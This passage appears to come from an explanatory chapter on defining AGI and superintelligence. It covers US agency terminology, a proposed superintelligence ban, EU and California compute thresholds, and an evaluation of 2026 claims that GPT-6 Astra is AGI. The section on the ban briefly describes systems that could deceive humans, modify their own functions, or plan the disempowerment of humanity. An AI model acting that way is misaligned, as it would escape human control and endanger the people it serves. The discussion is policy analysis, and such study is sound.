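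Agencies are using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement about supply chains, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises further cases. The immigration service asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Researchers use that spelling for a machine far more intelligent than any human. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

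A contractor can cope with this by checking which definition a document cites. The greater risk is that the public and Congress lose a term they need. Representative Ted Lieu of California said that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it, so "SI" could soon have different meanings in an agency's report and in a congressional hearing about that report.

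### AGI as a subject for study

Congress has used the term AGI where little depends on its exact meaning. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. Among other tasks, the committee must analyse technologies that could lead to AGI and work out how the department should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist. Its report is due by January 31, 2027.

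The members can disagree about what AGI is and still do useful work, because nobody pays a fine or loses a contract when they decide that something qualifies. They could study several definitions side by side. Microsoft and OpenAI needed to agree on one definition while their contract depended on a declaration of AGI.

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

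That description is clear enough for a petition but very hard to turn into a criminal law. Nobody can confirm that a system outperforms all humans at nearly everything until it exists, and by then the ban has failed. To stop its development, inspectors would have to recognise the project beforehand, and the company could claim it was aiming for a slightly less capable system. The description also leaves out a system that is far beyond any human at hacking and AI research but mediocre at many other things, though such a system could be just as hard to control.

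Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a more detailed attempt in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover two kinds of system. The first can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

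The second definition is much weaker than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people, and "a broad range" needn't mean most tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe a stricter definition, under which the ban covers systems that *exceed* human cognition. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale are illegal, because they translate, write code and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people. The defence could answer that no model met the standard for an employee on any task in Epoch AI's tests. Both sides would have good evidence, which is a problem because the law can send people to prison.

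Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This is a capability rule, and experts can test whether a system can help design weapons. The deception criterion is too broad as it stands, because it would cover a poker program that bluffs.

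A ban comes too late if its threshold is high and covers ordinary products if it is low. Supporters can reasonably reply that a petition only has to name the goal, and that drafters can find workable proxies, as the EU did with computation. The Sanders and Casar bill, which is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, would do something similar by pausing advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules.

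### Three systems under these rules

Suppose a company in California sells three models in the EU. One plays chess, one predicts the shapes of proteins, and one is a chatbot. Training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations for each of the first two and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the chatbot.

| Rule | Chess engine | Protein-structure model | Chatbot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose | No | No | Yes |
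| EU: presumed systemic risk | No | No | Yes |
| EU: rules on use | None for ordinary play | Depends on the product | A chatbot must tell users that it is AI; more duties if it screens job applicants |
| California: above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | No | No |
| US: legally AI, so officially "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar bill | No | Possibly, as a "precursor" | Arguably |

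One of the Commission's own examples is a chess engine that used ten times the computation in the indicator. The Commission excludes it because it can't generate language, images or video and does only one thing. The Commission gives no example about proteins, but it excludes the nearest case, a model of weather or physical systems, for the same reasons. A model that only predicts protein structures should also be excluded.

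The company has the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models because of its chatbot, but the chatbot falls below California's threshold, so the company could have to give the Commission a risk assessment that its home state wouldn't require. It could try to persuade the Commission that training with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations no longer puts a model among the most advanced.

The protein model is the most worrying case that the rules miss. If it could also design proteins, it might help an expert alter a toxin so that DNA suppliers fail to recognise it. Even then, neither the EU's general-purpose rules nor California's threshold would apply. Lowering the general threshold to cover it would also cover hundreds of harmless language models. A test for that particular ability would be better, along with a duty on DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

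### Drafting a rule

A good rule can base testing requirements on the amount of computation used to train a model, then use the test results to decide which precautions the developer must take. It also needs another way to cover small or specialised models, such as the Commission's power to designate them. Separate rules on use can cover the people who deploy a system.

The health ministry from the previous section needs a simpler rule for its village clinics. It could require approval for "any software that recommends a diagnosis or a dose to a patient without a doctor's review". This rule covers an old rule-based program like MYCIN as well as the newest chatbot, and a clinic manager can tell whether it applies. If the rule covered only "AGI", MYCIN would need no approval, even though its mistakes could kill patients.

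## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By the end of that week its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both said that AGI was here. Judging a claim like theirs takes five steps:

1. Name the definition of AGI that the claim relies on.
2. Fix the system, including its harness.
3. State the threshold that the system has to reach.
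4. List which parts of the definition someone has tested on that system.
5. Ask who benefits from the verdict.

The order matters, because someone who starts from the test results can nearly always find a definition that fits them.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's Greg Brockman was vaguer than the headlines about him. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that brought AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract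 and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman didn't commit to a particular model either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he said that AI was about to cross "most people's AGI threshold" and that the model to cross it might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

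Huang put it more bluntly on X on September 6, writing "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. This was his second such announcement of the year. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) covered the first, in March, when he was using podcaster Lex Fridman's definition, which was about building a billion-dollar company.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man's September statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's documents don't settle the definition, because they contain two. The charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the other definition is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the second definition meant, what the AI had to be smarter at, and with which tools.

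Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked many features of today's phones, and Astra might begin the AGI era in the same way. This generous reading may be right, but no test run in 2026 could count against such a claim, and the claim could turn out to be true even if Astra is not AGI.

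### Which system the claim is about

A claim about "Astra" can refer to the model in any of several setups. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze-like game, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, deal with moving guards, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts this as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help. Any of these setups could be the right one to judge, provided that the person making the claim says which one they mean.

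OpenAI's other models should be judged separately from Astra. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society explains that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore impressive evidence of what OpenAI can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. The formalising does count as Astra's work.

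Adding up the abilities of a company's models is a mistake for the same reason that ten narrow programs don't make one general program. The mistake is easy to make with results from later in the year, because Epoch AI's November tests of real work and ARC Prize's December scores were for GPT-6.2 Astra, a different model from GPT-6 Astra. Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra in its earlier round.

### Which tests Astra took

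The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's onwards, and concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Its best direct evidence was ARC-AGI-3, which Astra nearly completed. It also listed Astra's uneven results on ordinary benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks sets a score at which a system counts as general, and the percentages don't show how many people Astra would outperform.

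The Society had no results from Astra for some of the older proposals. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for conversation, which is unlikely to have got worse, but the evidence is still about a different system. The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed aspects of general intelligence. Its list of proposals also includes the coffee test, which would require connecting Astra to a robot.

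The Society also included ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on the list in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and sorted it roughly by how skilled a person would have to be to do each task.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
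| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. Each task may use about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The AI may be tailored to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on robotics.

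Eight is a very high bar because only six tasks are below the top level. A system has to manage at least two of the other four, and hardly any human could do that in addition to the six. Marcus and Brundage say that reaching eight would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't say that falling short would be evidence against it. A system that managed six could be AGI by many other definitions.

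On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra has since done work relevant to two of them. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, but they are small, turn-based puzzles, while the task covers "almost any" game, including fast ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the last task, but a later clarification requires a system to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

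### Astra against the main definitions

In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from outside researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That may be true of some benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the adapter gave Astra no advice about the games. EconoTimes (2026) noted the same month that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. This is more awkward for OpenAI, because a good score would have been the obvious evidence to show anyone who asked about the charter's definition.

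Bauschard describes another standard, a test of invention from Demis Hassabis. It involves training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Astra can't take this test because its training data includes relativity, so someone would have to train a new model.

This is how GPT-6 Astra stood against the main definitions in early December 2026:

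| Definition | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that do things nobody trained them to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | By this standard, the models of 2023 already qualified |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Astra beat the human baseline on the games, which cover a small part of the definition |
| Competent AGI (Levels of AGI) | Not shown | It would need comparison with skilled adults on a broad sample of tasks, and "most" has no percentage |
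| A well-educated adult's range of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not shown | The judges have until after 2027 |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | In Epoch AI's first round of tests, GPT-6 Astra's own work fell short of the standard for employees, and much paid work is physical |
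| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | No verdict possible | The wording doesn't say which humans, or at what |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict possible | Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it has no pass mark |
| Invention (Hassabis's 1910 test) | No verdict possible | Astra has already read the answer |

So the claim that Astra is AGI is true by the most generous definition here and unproven or doubtful by the stricter ones. "Not shown" leaves the question open, in three of those four rows mainly because nobody has finished the test.

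Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was more confident. He told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but a system could fail at a few such things and still meet most of these definitions.

A paper from June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had already applied a similar procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position, which is to decline to answer yes or no. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a classification of capabilities, a psychological profile or the efficiency of learning did not. The claim could not be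 judged under the economic definitions, because there was no evidence about AI replacing workers.

The paper also explains why the claim sounds stronger than it is. The phrase "a well-educated adult" comes from a demanding definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that covers the whole range of a person's abilities. "Many cognitive tasks" is a much easier standard. Combining the two phrases makes meeting the easier standard sound as impressive as meeting the harder one.

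However, its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has made some of it outdated. The paper cites a best contest score of 24% on an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, which is no longer good evidence that AI learns inefficiently. A single author also chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and acknowledges that others still need to try the method. The economic verdict has held up better because the results that would settle it are still missing.

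### Who benefits

The June paper lists five questions for any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who stands to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks, and who may change it. Someone who profits from a definition can still be right, but the paper likens such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which needs outside checking however good it is.

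One supporter called Huang the "most credible referee", according to Fortune (2026), while Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He obviously does, since customers who believe that more chips brought AGI have a reason to buy more from Nvidia. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) observes that Huang's sentence about AGI stood between one about the Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another about the chips still to come, which The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) puts at 400,000.

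OpenAI benefits commercially if people think the model it sells is AGI. Claiming AGI no longer gains the company anything under its contract with Microsoft, which makes Brockman's remark less suspicious but also easier to make. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports.

The doubters have interests too. Marcus has a public reputation as a sceptic and a bet with Brundage that he wins if AI falls short, although both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and people, so it would have less to do if the gap closed. The best protection against such bias is to look for results that went against the tester's interest or expectations. One example is ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer moves than people, when the foundation had expected AI to need more.

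### Earlier arrivals

In 2023 Microsoft researchers made a hedged claim about early signs of AGI, writing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of it, as reported in Scientific American. According to the June paper, people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that year, saying AGI was already here. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* sets out Agüera y Arcas's reasoning. A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. In people, though, other abilities can survive without language, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas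 replies that language and other abilities can't be cleanly separated in a language model.

In February 2026 a comment in *Nature* argued that human-level intelligence had arrived, and Huang made his first announcement a month later. These claims can't all give the date of the same event. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right, AGI arrived more than three years before Astra. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, whereas Astra learns unfamiliar games faster than most people. AI changed enormously between the first of these announcements and the last, but the word "AGI" alone doesn't show that change.

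### Goalposts, empty words and the Bay Area

One explanation for the continuing argument is that critics keep changing their standard for AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of this. The consultancy says he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge, because the tasks come from a December 2024 bet and the definition came out in October 2025. Marcus went back to an older standard. Forrester is right, though, that he has endorsed two very different standards.

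Checking dates is a good way to test an accusation that skeptics changed their standard for AGI after a system met it. ARC Prize said, when the best model was scoring 0.5% on its games, that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it can't have made this up to deny that Astra is AGI. But many people once thought that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would be intelligent, and few now treat that as enough. Some of this change is fair, because a test is only a proxy for an ability, and when a machine passes without having the rest of that ability, researchers ought to find a better test.

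Definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. In 1970, according to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. Most definitions today leave out greasing a car and fighting. Agüera y Arcas thinks the standard has risen instead, and told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

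Another explanation is that the concept of AGI is empty, but it has some clear cases. Nobody thinks that Deep Blue had AGI, and hardly anyone would deny it to a machine that could learn and do everything people can. Johnson comes close to calling the concept empty when she says that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition undermines her conclusion as much as the opposite one. The June paper more carefully suggests that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like some words in politics and art, so people will go on disagreeing about it however much evidence they share. That seems right about borderline cases.

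The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has offered a third explanation, comparing AGI with driving to the Bay Area. The area's edges are vague, but this matters only as one gets near. Someone leaving New York can just say "the Bay Area", because the drive is nearly 3,000 miles and San Francisco and San Jose are only about 50 miles apart. In Fremont, which lies between the two cities, the driver has to choose one. Similarly, an AGI in 2023 and one in 2033 would have looked about equally distant to John McCarthy in 1955, but most of the argument now is about the difference between them.

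This explanation fits the evidence best. It shows why a loose word was useful to researchers for decades and then became less useful, without supposing that anyone was dishonest or that the word never meant anything. It doesn't account for all of the disagreement about Astra, because some of that is over facts. Marcus expects Astra to do badly at open-ended tasks in the real world, and people can test that whatever they call the model.

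The comparison also understates how far apart definitions of AGI can be. San Jose is about an hour's drive from San Francisco, but an AI that meets one definition of AGI may be nowhere near meeting another. A system that could do all the world's office work might still be years from being able to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
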